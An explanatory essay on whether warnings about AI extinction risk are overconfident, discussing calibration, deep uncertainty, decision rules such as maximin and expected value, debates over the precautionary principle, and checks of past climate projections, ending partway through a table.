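# Is concern about advanced AI overconfident? Precaution under uncertain, high-stakes risks

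## What overconfidence, deep uncertainty and precaution mean

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence think that future systems could kill everyone, and a few have estimated the probability. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, gave his personal view that the chance of this happening within a decade was above 10%, according to the Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Many people find such an extinction estimate, or "p(doom)", arrogant because they think nobody could know such a thing. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a columnist answered that AI "is not poised to extinguish humankind", which people who share Hubinger's worry find arrogant for much the same reason. Each side is accusing the other of overconfidence, which means holding a belief more firmly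 than the evidence, or one's record of being right, warrants. Those who warn of extinction usually add that they don't need to know, because uncertainty about a very large harm is itself a reason for caution. That is the idea behind the precautionary principle, a family of rules best known from environmental policy.

### What people mean by hubris

"Hubris" can refer to the mistake of thinking that humans can create or destroy something so large, that anyone can foresee it, or that anyone can control it. These accusations apply to different people, and answering one doesn't answer the others.

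Doubts about whether humans can build such powerful AI or destroy humanity mostly count against those who warn of the danger. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, claims that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI cannot create superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. If he is right, both the companies and their critics overestimate what the companies can build. Other sceptics are more doubtful about extinction than about superintelligence. In 2025, Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate as three ways humanity might end. The Los Angeles Times reports that they found all three require human action and that anyone attempting one would face significant constraints.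 They also conceded that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out", a much weaker conclusion than that of the newspaper's columnist.

People who call AI worriers arrogant usually mean that they claim too much foresight. Vermeer says that extinction forecasts are "better understood as prophecies", because they all rest on assumptions that nobody can test. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* makes the complaint more rudely, describing AI researchers as trading probabilities that they have no framework to assign. But the complaint applies to dismissals as well. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, treats AI extinction as a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else, and his title is also a forecast. Someone with no framework for assigning a probability of 10% has no obvious basis for assigning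 zero either. A sceptic can reasonably reply that most of the disasters people imagine never happen, so a low number is the right place to start, but the sceptic then has to say how low.

Critics accuse those building advanced AI of overrating their control over it, and these critics are often the same people who warn about its dangers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, said that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making sure it acts as humans intend.

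One can consistently think that AI companies overestimate their control over the technology and that their critics overestimate their ability to predict its effects. Some people who warn about AI come close to saying this themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview, he said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk and that people should therefore be cautious.

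### Overconfidence and calibration

Psychologists give "overconfidence" a more exact meaning, or rather three. In 2008 Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, pointed out that researchers had been studying different things under one name:

- **Overestimation** is rating one's own performance, control or chance of success too highly. A student believes he answered five questions out of ten correctly and in fact got three.
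- **Overplacement** is wrongly believing oneself better than others. A student guesses that hers was the top score, when half the class beat it.
- **Overprecision** is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate.

Researchers measure overprecision by asking people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and then to give a range they are 90% sure contains the true value. If people judged their own knowledge well, nine in ten of these ranges would contain it. In the studies that Moore and Healy cite, fewer than half do.

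All three kinds of overconfidence could occur in the debate about AI. A company that overrates its ability to control its systems is overestimating. A pessimistic or optimistic forecaster who assumes they have seen something that equally informed people missed may be overplacing themselves. An extinction estimate of 99%, or of practically zero, is overprecise if the evidence can't support that much certainty.

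Overprecision is probably the most useful of these ideas here, because it can go with pessimism as easily as with optimism. Moore and Healy imagine 100 students who are all at least 90% sure that they scored below five on a quiz, when 20 of them scored above it. Those students are overconfident even though they think they did badly. Overprecision is also more consistent than overestimation and overplacement, which often reverse. On easy tasks, for example, people tend to underestimate how well they did. Changing how researchers ask the question makes overprecision larger or smaller but doesn't turn it into its opposite. Most of this evidence comes from quizzes and similar tasks, so it is a reason to suspect narrow ranges in general, but it doesn't show that any particular AI researcher or columnist is overconfident.

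People can also overestimate without being vain. Suppose a student expects to score five on a quiz, does badly, and leaves with only a vague sense of how it went. Her best estimate lies between five and the score that her vague sense suggests, and the vaguer the sense, the closer she should stay to five. So she will tend to overestimate her score after a hard quiz and underestimate it after an easy one, even though she is reasoning sensibly. Moore and Healy also cite the finding that people overestimate small risks, such as the risk of injury in a terrorist attack. For the same reason, honest people with vague information could easily overstate the risk from AI if it is tiny, and would tend to understate it if it is large.

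The usual test for overprecision in forecasts is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 10% if about one in ten of the events she gave that probability happened, but not if three in ten did. The test needs many forecasts with known outcomes, so it can't be applied to forecasts of human extinction alone, which can happen at most once.

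One event is usually weak evidence about whether a probability forecast was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone within a decade, another gives 1%, and an observer thinks beforehand that each is equally likely to have the right number. Everyone survives the decade. The first forecaster gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the observer's confidence in the first should fall from 50% to about 48%. If the catastrophe had happened, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Collecting estimates from a hundred more researchers doesn't help, because they would all be about the same event. An uneventful decade is much stronger evidence against an extreme forecast. If the first forecaster had said 99%, the observer's confidence in her would fall from 50% to 1%. To challenge a less extreme forecast, critics have to examine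 the argument behind it or the forecaster's record on other questions.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

The complaint that nobody has a framework for assigning these probabilities is old in economics. Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they don't know this. He thought this usually happens because the situation is "in a high degree unique", so there is no group of instances to count.

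Later writers make further distinctions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses "uncertainty" when people know the possible outcomes but have no precise probabilities for them, and "ignorance" when they don't know all the outcomes. "Deep uncertainty" is a convenient term for both, since in either case nobody can reliably state the probabilities or get others to agree on them, and sometimes the list of outcomes is incomplete. Superintelligence looks like a clear example. There are no earlier cases from which to estimate probabilities, informed people disagree widely, and Hinton, after naming several ways in which AI could kill people, added that there were "countless other ways".

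Knight did not conclude that the numbers should be rejected altogether, though this seems to favour those who do reject them. He wrote that when a decision concerns only a single instance, the difference between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty does not affect how people act. A person who has to act turns an opinion into something like "so many successes in so many trials" and treats it as he would any other probability. Knight then added that most decisions are not really isolated, since a person makes many of them and the errors partly cancel out. For the same reason, a forecaster's record on other questions has some value. The one exception Knight allowed was a decision with a person's whole fortune or life at stake, and a decision that risks everybody's life would seem to qualify.

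So Hinton isn't obviously contradicting himself when he says nobody can estimate the chance and then offers 10%. He is reporting how seriously he takes the possibility, in the form people find easiest to act on, and it would be a mistake to treat the 10% as a measurement.

### Three rules for choosing

The number matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose a government must either let a new technology proceed or pause it, and nobody knows whether it is safe. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better. "Regret" is the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances.

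| Option | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1000 | −1000 | 1050 |
| Pause | 60 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of pausing is 50 and the worst outcome of proceeding is −1000, so a government that follows maximin pauses.

Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the technology turns out safe, a government that paused has missed out on 40. If it turns out dangerous, a government that went ahead is 1050 worse off than it needed to be. A government following minimax regret therefore also pauses. Neither rule requires a probability, which makes both attractive under deep uncertainty.

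Expected value does require probabilities, because it is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives an example with enormous stakes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He says he doesn't really know how worried to be, but that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

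Let *p* be the probability that the technology in the table is dangerous. Proceeding has an expected value of 100(1 − *p*) − 1000*p*, or 100 − 1100*p*. Pausing has an expected value of 60(1 − *p*) + 50*p*, or 60 − 10*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 40/1090, about 3.7%, and pausing has the higher expected value when *p* is above that.

A disagreement about *p* affects the choice only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of 3.7%, the probability below which proceeding is worth more than pausing. At 10%, proceeding is worth −10 and pausing 59. At 90%, the figures are −890 and 51. Two people who put the danger at 10% and 90% should therefore both vote to pause, even though one of them must be badly wrong. At 0.4%, proceeding is worth about 96 and pausing about 60, so someone with that estimate should vote to proceed. Showing that someone's 90% is overconfident doesn't refute the policy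 she recommends. A critic of the pause has to defend a probability below 3.7%, and saying that nobody can know the probability doesn't show that it is that low.

The 3.7% threshold depends heavily on the invented payoffs. If the disaster were a hundred times worse (−100,000), the threshold would fall to about 0.04%, and even the person who estimates 0.4% should pause. If pausing did little good, so that a dangerous technology still had a payoff of −900 after a pause, the threshold would rise to about 29%, and people who estimate 10% and 90% would reach different decisions. Whether a pause would work may therefore deserve as much attention as the extinction estimate.

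Maximin and minimax regret can also lead to different choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about a dying lake. Adding iron acetate would do some harm to animals that drink the water (−5), and losing the lake would be worse (−12). Scientists disagree about whether the treatment would save the lake, the lake would recover without it, or the lake will die either way. The worst case with treatment is a dead lake and harmed animals (−17), compared with −12 for doing nothing, so the maximin choice is to do nothing. The largest regret is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for doing nothing, so the minimax regret choice is to treat it. Hansson regards leaving the lake alone as the precautionary choice, while other writers prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits forgone. Telling people to be cautious therefore doesn't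 settle what they should do, even if they agree on all the numbers.

Maximin can also look absurd. A follower of maximin would choose an option that yields 7 or 6 over one that yields 15 or 5, even if the second option had a 99% chance of yielding 15. Its defenders therefore apply it only under special conditions, which include a realistic threat and an unacceptable worst outcome.

### The precautionary principle

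The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which lack of proof of a serious harm does not, by itself, justify failing to guard against it. Asbestos is a standard example of the problem these rules address. Regulators disregarded the danger to people's lungs until the causal link was scientifically proven, by which time it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

Two texts dominate the discussion. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) holds that states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective steps to protect the environment. The second text, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), came out of a meeting that the Science and Environmental Health Network convened in January 1998. The 32 participants, who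 included scientists, lawyers, activists and a farmer, agreed that people should take precautionary measures against threats of harm even when science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. They also agreed that whoever proposes an activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof.

Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, describe the philosopher Neil Manson's 2002 argument that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts: a harm, a state of knowledge about whether the activity causes that harm, and a remedy. Comparing the two texts shows how much they differ.

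| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to human health or the environment |
| State of knowledge | A threat, without full scientific certainty | A threat, with some causes and effects not fully established |
| Remedy | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures of no stated kind |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever proposes the activity |

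The Rio Declaration is the usual example of a weak version of the precautionary principle, on which uncertainty does not excuse inaction. It is so weak that, as Turner and Hartzell observe, someone who takes no precautions at all still complies with it, provided he doesn't give scientific uncertainty as his reason. He could say that the measures cost too much. The Wingspread Statement is a strong version, which calls for precaution and puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk.

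The burden of proof matters most when neither side can meet it. In the invented example, a regulator with no precautionary rule might have to show that the probability of danger is above 3.7% before ordering a pause. A strong rule could instead require the developer to show that it is below 3.7%. If neither can be shown, the strong rule delays a technology that would otherwise go ahead. SEHN's own interpretation is stricter, since it would have those responsible for an activity vouch for its "harmlessness", which few developers of any technology could do.

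The part about knowledge can link precaution to overconfidence, because some philosophers treat the principle as a rule about what to believe. Hans Jonas, an early advocate, wanted people to give "the prophecy of doom" more heed than "the prophecy of bliss". As advice about belief, this means giving evidence of danger more weight than equally good evidence of safety, and critics object that it will distort people's picture of the world. Anyone who estimated the risk of extinction that way would deserve the charge of overconfidence. But a rule about action can achieve most of what the principle is for. In the example above, a person who thinks the danger is only 5% should still pause, and she doesn't need to raise her estimate to 50% to justify it.

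The remedy is just as open. Turner and Hartzell list four things that a "precautionary measure" might be: giving up the risky activity, making the harm less likely, making it smaller, or arranging in advance to repair the damage. Extinction is a case of ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, so repair is no use against it. The other three measures still leave people who take the danger seriously plenty of room to disagree. Gowers joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Coxon called for companies to coordinate and raised the possibility of temporarily restricting further increases in AI capabilities.

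## Arguments for and against a precautionary rule

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner made the best-known attempt to base a precautionary rule on maximin, using criteria from John Rawls's work on justice to say when it applies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold:

1. Nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or what people do know is extremely insecure.
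2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin would guarantee them.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's example is insurance. A homeowner pays a premium she will probably never get back, because she won't much miss the money and couldn't afford to lose the house. The example fits the conditions about gains and unacceptable outcomes well but the condition about ignorance poorly, since insurers have good statistics on house fires. Buying insurance is sensible even for someone who knows the odds, so the example doesn't show that ignorance calls for a special rule.

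Most real decisions fall between known odds and no odds. In the invented example of a government deciding whether to let a technology proceed, pausing had the higher expected value whenever the probability of danger was above 3.7%. If informed people's estimates range from 5% to 40%, nobody has a reliable probability, but expected value still favours the pause. Maximin can change the decision only if some credible estimates are below 3.7%. When estimates fall on both sides of 3.7%, expected value gives no clear answer and maximin favours the pause. When they are all below it, maximin still favours the pause but is harder to defend, because expected value favours proceeding on every credible estimate.

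Greg Bognar argues that maximin is unnecessary even when the probabilities are completely unknown. A decision-maker can treat the outcomes as equally likely and maximise expected value, which he thinks gives the same answers as Gardiner's rule wherever that rule applies. In the example, a 50% chance of danger makes proceeding worth −450 and pausing worth 55, so the government pauses. But the answer depends on how one lists the outcomes. Someone who lists thirty ways for the technology to be safe and one way for it to be dangerous puts the probability of danger at 1 in 31, about 3.2%, and should proceed. Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for this kind of mistake, in which people treat real life as though it had the known odds of a casino.

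The condition about gains is probably the hardest to meet. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, asks whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or delay large improvements in the lives of millions. Anyone who takes the delay seriously cares a good deal about gains above the minimum. Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. The condition can then hold even if the gains are enormous, but a critic who thinks that curing diseases could justify a small chance of disaster will deny that it does.

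Gardiner's argument also requires a precaution that guarantees an acceptable result. Catriona McKinnon's climate example meets this condition because the worst outcome of taking precautions is "Unnecessary Expenditure", while the worst outcome of not taking them is "Methane Nightmare", in which survival on Earth becomes very difficult or impossible. But if the precautions might fail, both options have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either, even if the precautions cut the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 1%. A pause in AI development that some developers might ignore would have this problem.

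Gardiner called his version a "core" principle, and *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects to the name. It describes several precautionary practices from navigation and argues that together they match people's intuitions better than any single rule. That may well be true, but maximin could still be right in the cases that meet Gardiner's conditions.

### Precautions carry risks too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a more damaging objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. He takes them to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. But every option carries some such risk. If a regulator approves a new drug, it might have a fatal side effect, and if she refuses, patients who needed it might die. A rule that forbids every possible risk forbids both decisions,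 so it leaves her paralysed.

Defenders reply that hardly anyone proposes a rule like that. Most formulations mention serious harm, and the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This fairly answers the claim that all precautionary principles are paralysing, but defenders still have to explain how a regulator should compare the risks of a precaution with the risks it is meant to reduce.

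Daniel Steel answers that a precaution must be proportionate, by which he means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the standard used to recommend it doesn't also count against it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions. To apply this, a regulator picks a safety target, treats missing it as the harm, and requires as little evidence of harm as she can without making the rule contradict itself.

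Suppose an advocate of precaution has a rule to prevent anything that could kill a million people, given a credible account of how it would happen. She proposes pausing a technology because there is a credible account of how it could do this. A critic objects that the pause would kill a million people by delaying medical treatments. If his account is just as credible, her rule both supports the pause and counts against it. She would have to demand better evidence on both sides or find a precaution that doesn't delay the treatments. If he can say only that a pause might do harm somehow, her rule still supports it. Steel's consistency requirement therefore answers Sunstein without ignoring the dangers of precaution, provided that people hold both sides to the same standard.

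The efficiency requirement achieves less. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, points out that the requirement is to buy a given amount of precaution as cheaply as possible, which doesn't settle how much to buy. One government might aim to keep the chance of disaster below 1% and another below 0.001%, and both could be consistent and efficient at very different costs.

Sunstein supports a narrower rule, which he calls an anti-catastrophe principle. When nobody can assign probabilities to catastrophic harms, he thinks regulators can reasonably concentrate on avoiding the worst case, as long as they also consider the costs of doing so. This is close to Gardiner's position. The two disagree less about how to respond to such harms than about whether "the precautionary principle" is a useful name for that response.

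Sunstein also thinks that weak versions are trivial, because everybody agrees that a lack of absolute proof doesn't justify inaction. Steel disagrees. He treats the weak version as a restriction on which methods regulators may use. For example, a cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities. If a regulator has none and won't act without an analysis, she is using uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. A rule against that has consequences, although it doesn't specify which precaution she should take.

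### Which threats count

If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify precaution, it can justify nearly anything. Martin Peterson formulated a rule that excludes any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently terrible outcome. Applied literally, this rule would usually leave no options. Neil Manson similarly pointed out that any precaution could itself lead to catastrophe in the long run, so the mere possibility of catastrophe is a reason both for and against taking it.

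Munthe compares the urgency that some writers attach to existential risks with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live as a believer because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs any earthly sacrifice. He calls such risks black holes because, if the loss would be total, there always seems to be a reason to spend more on studying or preventing it, until nothing is left for anything else.

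Olle Häggström, who thinks existential risks deserve more attention, has several replies to this comparison. One is that religions make incompatible demands, so the wager doesn't support any particular action. Munthe answers that people can imagine just as many incompatible catastrophes. Häggström also says that there is better evidence for the existential risks he worries about than for damnation. Munthe objects that any cut-off for ignoring poorly supported threats is arbitrary. He adds that a cut-off is hard to reconcile with the original reason for worrying, that a big enough harm deserves attention even when it is very uncertain.

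Häggström seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange about evidence, because a somewhat arbitrary cut-off can still be better than none. David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle recommends reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible. He considers a threat plausible if scientific arguments support it, and he judges those arguments by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, precision and whether anything similar has happened before. This test doesn't require a probability. It would exclude a catastrophe for which nobody can suggest a mechanism, but it wouldn't settle a disagreement between scientists about whether a proposed mechanism would work.

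A precautionary rule also doesn't need the same cut-off for every decision. Alan Randall's version has three adjustable parts: the strength of the evidence, the seriousness of the threat and the strength of the remedy. A remedy likely to produce more evidence needs less evidence to justify it. A regulator could therefore order tests based on a plausible argument and still refuse to order a ban.

A sliding scale doesn't entirely avoid Munthe's black hole. If the evidence required keeps falling as the harm gets worse, it might fall to almost nothing when the harm is extinction. For ordinary products, institutions such as drug regulators deal with this by deciding in advance how much evidence is enough. Munthe thinks this is harder to defend when the possible loss is total. He sketches two ways to limit spending. One depends on whether a "good enough" option is available, and the other, which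 he finds only slightly more promising, relies on pragmatic considerations.

### Peterson's impossibility argument

In 2006 Peterson made the more technical objection that the precautionary principle contradicts other rules of rational choice. Stewart sets out Peterson's two proofs and then extends them.

One proof concerns a simple version of the principle, which says that a person should prefer whichever of two acts is less likely to lead to a fatal outcome, and should be indifferent between them if they are equally likely to lead to one. Peterson adds three premises. The first, called covariance, is that the less likely a bad outcome is, the better, everything else being equal. The second is that people can rank all their options. The third is a dominance condition, roughly that one act is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

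Consider two policies that differ only in how likely they are to bring a small or a large benefit.

| | Catastrophe | Small benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Policy B | 10% | 30% | 60% |

The chance of catastrophe is the same, so this version of the precautionary principle requires indifference. Covariance requires preferring policy B, so nobody can satisfy both.

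A defender can answer this objection by dropping the requirement of indifference. Precaution allows people to take the larger benefit when the danger is the same, and Stewart concedes that defenders might reject this part of the principle. The remaining rule is still crude. If the death of a million people and the death of everyone both count as fatal outcomes, it favors a 10% chance that everyone dies over an 11% chance that a million do.

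Peterson's other proof is more of a problem because its precautionary premise is much weaker. The premise requires people to avoid the act more likely to be fatal only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. Peterson thought no supporter of precaution could reasonably reject it.

In this proof, the problem comes from a premise about trade-offs that Peterson calls the Archimedean condition. Suppose an option gets worse because a very good outcome becomes less likely and a mediocre one more likely. Under the condition, some non-negligible reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for this. Two options can therefore be equally good even though one is more likely to end in catastrophe. Ranking and dominance are premises in this proof too.

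Peterson's precautionary premise conflicts with the trade-off premise. Suppose a difference of one percentage point in the chance of catastrophe is large enough for the precautionary premise to apply. One option has a 5% chance of catastrophe and will otherwise probably bring a small benefit. The other has a 6% chance and will otherwise probably bring an enormous benefit. The precautionary premise rules out the riskier option however large the benefit is. The trade-off premise implies that, for some pair of options like this, the riskier one is just as good.

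### Deep uncertainty and values that nobody can compare

Many people thought Peterson's proof covered the wrong cases. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objected that Peterson's assumptions exclude the situations in which people most want a precautionary principle. In those situations, people often can't say which of two events is more likely, or even list the outcomes properly. They may also face incommensurable values, where neither of two outcomes is better but the two aren't equally good. Stewart's examples include a conflict between someone's patriotism and her pacifism.

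Stewart shows that much weaker assumptions are enough. He assumes only that people can say which options in a given set are acceptable, not that they can rank them. Two options can both be acceptable because they are equally good or because nobody can compare them. He also allows for pairs of events whose likelihoods nobody can compare. His proofs use neither ranking nor dominance, so rejecting those assumptions doesn't help a defender of precaution.

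Stewart also weakens the trade-off premise, so that it requires only at least one pair of options in which the one with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe is still acceptable. The two options must have the same possible outcomes, exactly one of which is catastrophic, and none may be negligibly unlikely. This deals with Steel's objection that there is no non-arbitrary way to say what would "precisely" offset a given increase in risk, because Stewart's version doesn't require a precise offset.

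The contradiction now follows almost immediately, because the precautionary premise rules out the riskier option in every such pair and the trade-off premise allows it in some. Stewart's proof convincingly shows that people who would ever accept a noticeably higher chance of catastrophe for a large enough benefit can't also hold that doing so is always wrong, but it doesn't show which premise to give up.

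Defenders of precaution have several ways out:

- They can reject trade-offs of this kind altogether. Then no benefit short of preventing a catastrophe, including saving many lives, could justify a noticeable increase in the risk of one. People who treat ruin as a special kind of harm accept something close to this, as in the dispute over genetically modified crops.
- They can let the size of the benefit affect how much extra risk counts as "sufficiently" more. This is sensible, but the principle then permits the weighing of costs and benefits that strong versions were supposed to limit.
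- They can restrict the principle to cases where nobody can say which option is more likely to cause a catastrophe. There is no contradiction in those cases, but the principle goes silent as soon as somebody learns enough to compare the likelihoods.
- They can use maximin. When two options share the same worst outcome, maximin rejects neither, so it doesn't satisfy Peterson's precautionary premise and his proof doesn't apply to it. The price is that maximin gives no help when every option carries some chance of the same catastrophe.
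- They can say, as Steel does of the weak version, that the principle governs how people make decisions and doesn't choose between options. Stewart takes no position on such interpretations. A principle of this kind needs another rule to do the choosing.

Letting the size of the benefit matter probably gives up the least of these, and Stewart describes a way to do so while keeping some precaution. People start with a range of probabilities they can't rule out. They keep only the options that have the highest expected value at some probability in that range, then choose the one whose lowest expected value across the range is highest.

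Suppose the government in the earlier example can't rule out any probability of danger between 1% and 10%. It can also choose a permanent ban, worth 52 whether or not the technology is dangerous. Plain maximin selects the ban because its worst payoff is 52, compared with 50 for pausing. Stewart's rule eliminates the ban, since pausing is worth at least 59 at every probability in the range. The rule keeps proceeding, which is best at 1%, and pausing, which is best at 10%. The lowest expected value is −10 for proceeding and 59 for pausing, so the government pauses. If the range were only 1% to 3%, proceeding would be best throughout, so it would be the only option left and precaution would play no role.

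Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, putting avoiding catastrophe before maximising expected value. Stewart admits that some people will dislike both orders, because a huge gain in safety should justify some loss of expected value, and a huge gain in expected value should justify some loss of safety. His own rule also depends heavily on who sets the range of probabilities. With payoffs like these, someone who insists on including a 50% chance of danger can get a pause approved in nearly any case, and someone who excludes everything above 3% can prevent one.

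### Waiting, and risks that add up

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision can't be undone and people may learn more later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Clearing a rainforest, for example, rules out almost every other use of it. This argument supports precaution without assuming maximin or risk aversion.

In the running example, suppose the probability of danger is 2%. Proceeding is worth 78 and a permanent pause about 60, so the government should proceed if those are its only choices. Now suppose that a year's delay would reveal for certain whether the technology is dangerous, but would lower the payoff from a safe technology from 100 to 95. The government would get 95 if the technology is safe, and would pause and get 50 if it is dangerous, so waiting is worth about 94. With these payoffs, a delay beats proceeding whenever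 the probability of danger is above about 0.5%, compared with 3.7% for a permanent pause.

This is a good argument for a delay only if people will learn something during it. It can also support acting sooner. Greenhouse gases, for example, stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, so failing to cut emissions is hard to reverse too.

In *Time for caution*, Thoma (2022) raises a difficulty about applying precaution repeatedly. People often recommend precautionary principles as a guard against procrastination, but the risks big enough to trigger one typically build up over time. Suppose an activity has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the government takes precautions only against risks above 1%. If it considers each year separately, it never acts, even though the chance of catastrophe over a century is about 9.5%. Thoma concludes that a precautionary principle has to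 limit what people do over time, which the usual formulations don't make clear.

She then argues that even a principle of this kind invites delay. Its thresholds are vague, so no single year of waiting ever seems to cross them. People also tend to ignore risks they have already survived. A government that allows itself a total risk of 1% may have used up most of it after nine uneventful years, but it will be tempted to consider only the 0.1% still to come. In one sense the government is right, because past risks can't hurt anyone now. Thoma's argument is therefore a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a precautionary rule will make governments act in time.

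### The proactionary principle

Some critics want to replace the precautionary principle with its opposite. In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed a "proactionary principle", which starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. It puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions and requires them to count the opportunities that would be lost. He also wants people to judge risks by the available science, not by popular fears.

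Part of this is compatible with a moderate precautionary principle. Steel and Resnik both want measures to be proportionate, and Resnik's test of plausibility depends on science. The main disagreement is about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. More would usually let an innovation go ahead, while the Wingspread participants would require its developer to show first that it was safe enough. An advantage of this requirement is that it gives developers a reason to look for evidence of harm. If a product is legal until somebody proves it dangerous, its maker may prefer not to investigate the risks.

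The best argument for More's side is that technology improves by trial and error, and that many inventions that now make people safer exist only because somebody took a risk. This argument is strong against heavy restrictions on products that regulators can recall or repair, but much weaker against restrictions on a technology that might cause human extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from the error.

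## Climate warnings checked against later measurements

Enough time has passed to check the charge that climate scientists are overconfident. They have published projections of global warming since 1970, which can now be compared with decades of temperature records.

In a 2012 radio interview, James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican who twice chaired the Senate's environment committee, said it was outrageous arrogance to think that human beings could change what God was doing in the climate. In 2015 he voted for a Senate amendment that called climate change real, but said that the climate had always changed and that people weren't powerful enough to change it.

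This charge of hubris is about scale, which is hard to judge by intuition. An essay in the magazine Asterisk that is mostly critical of the climate movement estimates that the world produced some 35 billion barrels of oil, 9 billion tons of coal and 145 trillion cubic feet of natural gas in 2024. Burning a kilogram of any of these releases more than a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The air now holds about 50% more carbon dioxide than it did before industrialisation. Nobody can test Inhofe's claim about God, but if his claim about the climate were right, projections of man-made warming should have failed.

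In 2011 the climate scientists Judith Curry and Peter Webster argued in *Climate Science and the Uncertainty Monster* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, was more confident than its own account of the uncertainties could justify. This charge of overprecision could be true even if the projections proved accurate.

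### Seventeen old projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 against later temperature measurements. It compared each projection's temperature trend, from the year of publication to 2017 or the end of the projection if sooner, with the trends in five observational records. It counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero.

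Ten of the 17 were consistent. Four had projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection can be wrong about how much greenhouse gas people will emit or about how the climate will respond. To test the response separately, Hausfather and colleagues compared how much warming each projection had per unit of "forcing", rather than re-running the old models with the actual emissions. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause, measured in watts per square metre. Multiplying the warming per unit of forcing by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, gives a figure in degrees that they call the implied transient climate response.

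Suppose a scientist projected 0.6°C of warming from an extra 1.5 watts per square metre, and the world warmed by 0.4°C after an extra 1 watt. The projection was 50% too warm. But both sets of figures imply about 1.5°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, so the scientist estimated the climate's response correctly and the error came from overestimating emissions.

On this measure 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Nine passed both tests, and these are the other eight:

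| Projection | Temperature alone | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell 1970 | Consistent | Too high |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | Too cool | Too low |
| Nordhaus 1977 | Too warm | Consistent |
| Schneider and Thompson 1981 | Too warm | Consistent |
| Hansen 1981, scenario 2a | Too cool | Consistent |
| Hansen 1988, scenario A | Too warm | Consistent |
| Hansen 1988, scenario B | Too warm | Consistent |
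| Hansen 1988, scenario C | Too cool | Too high |

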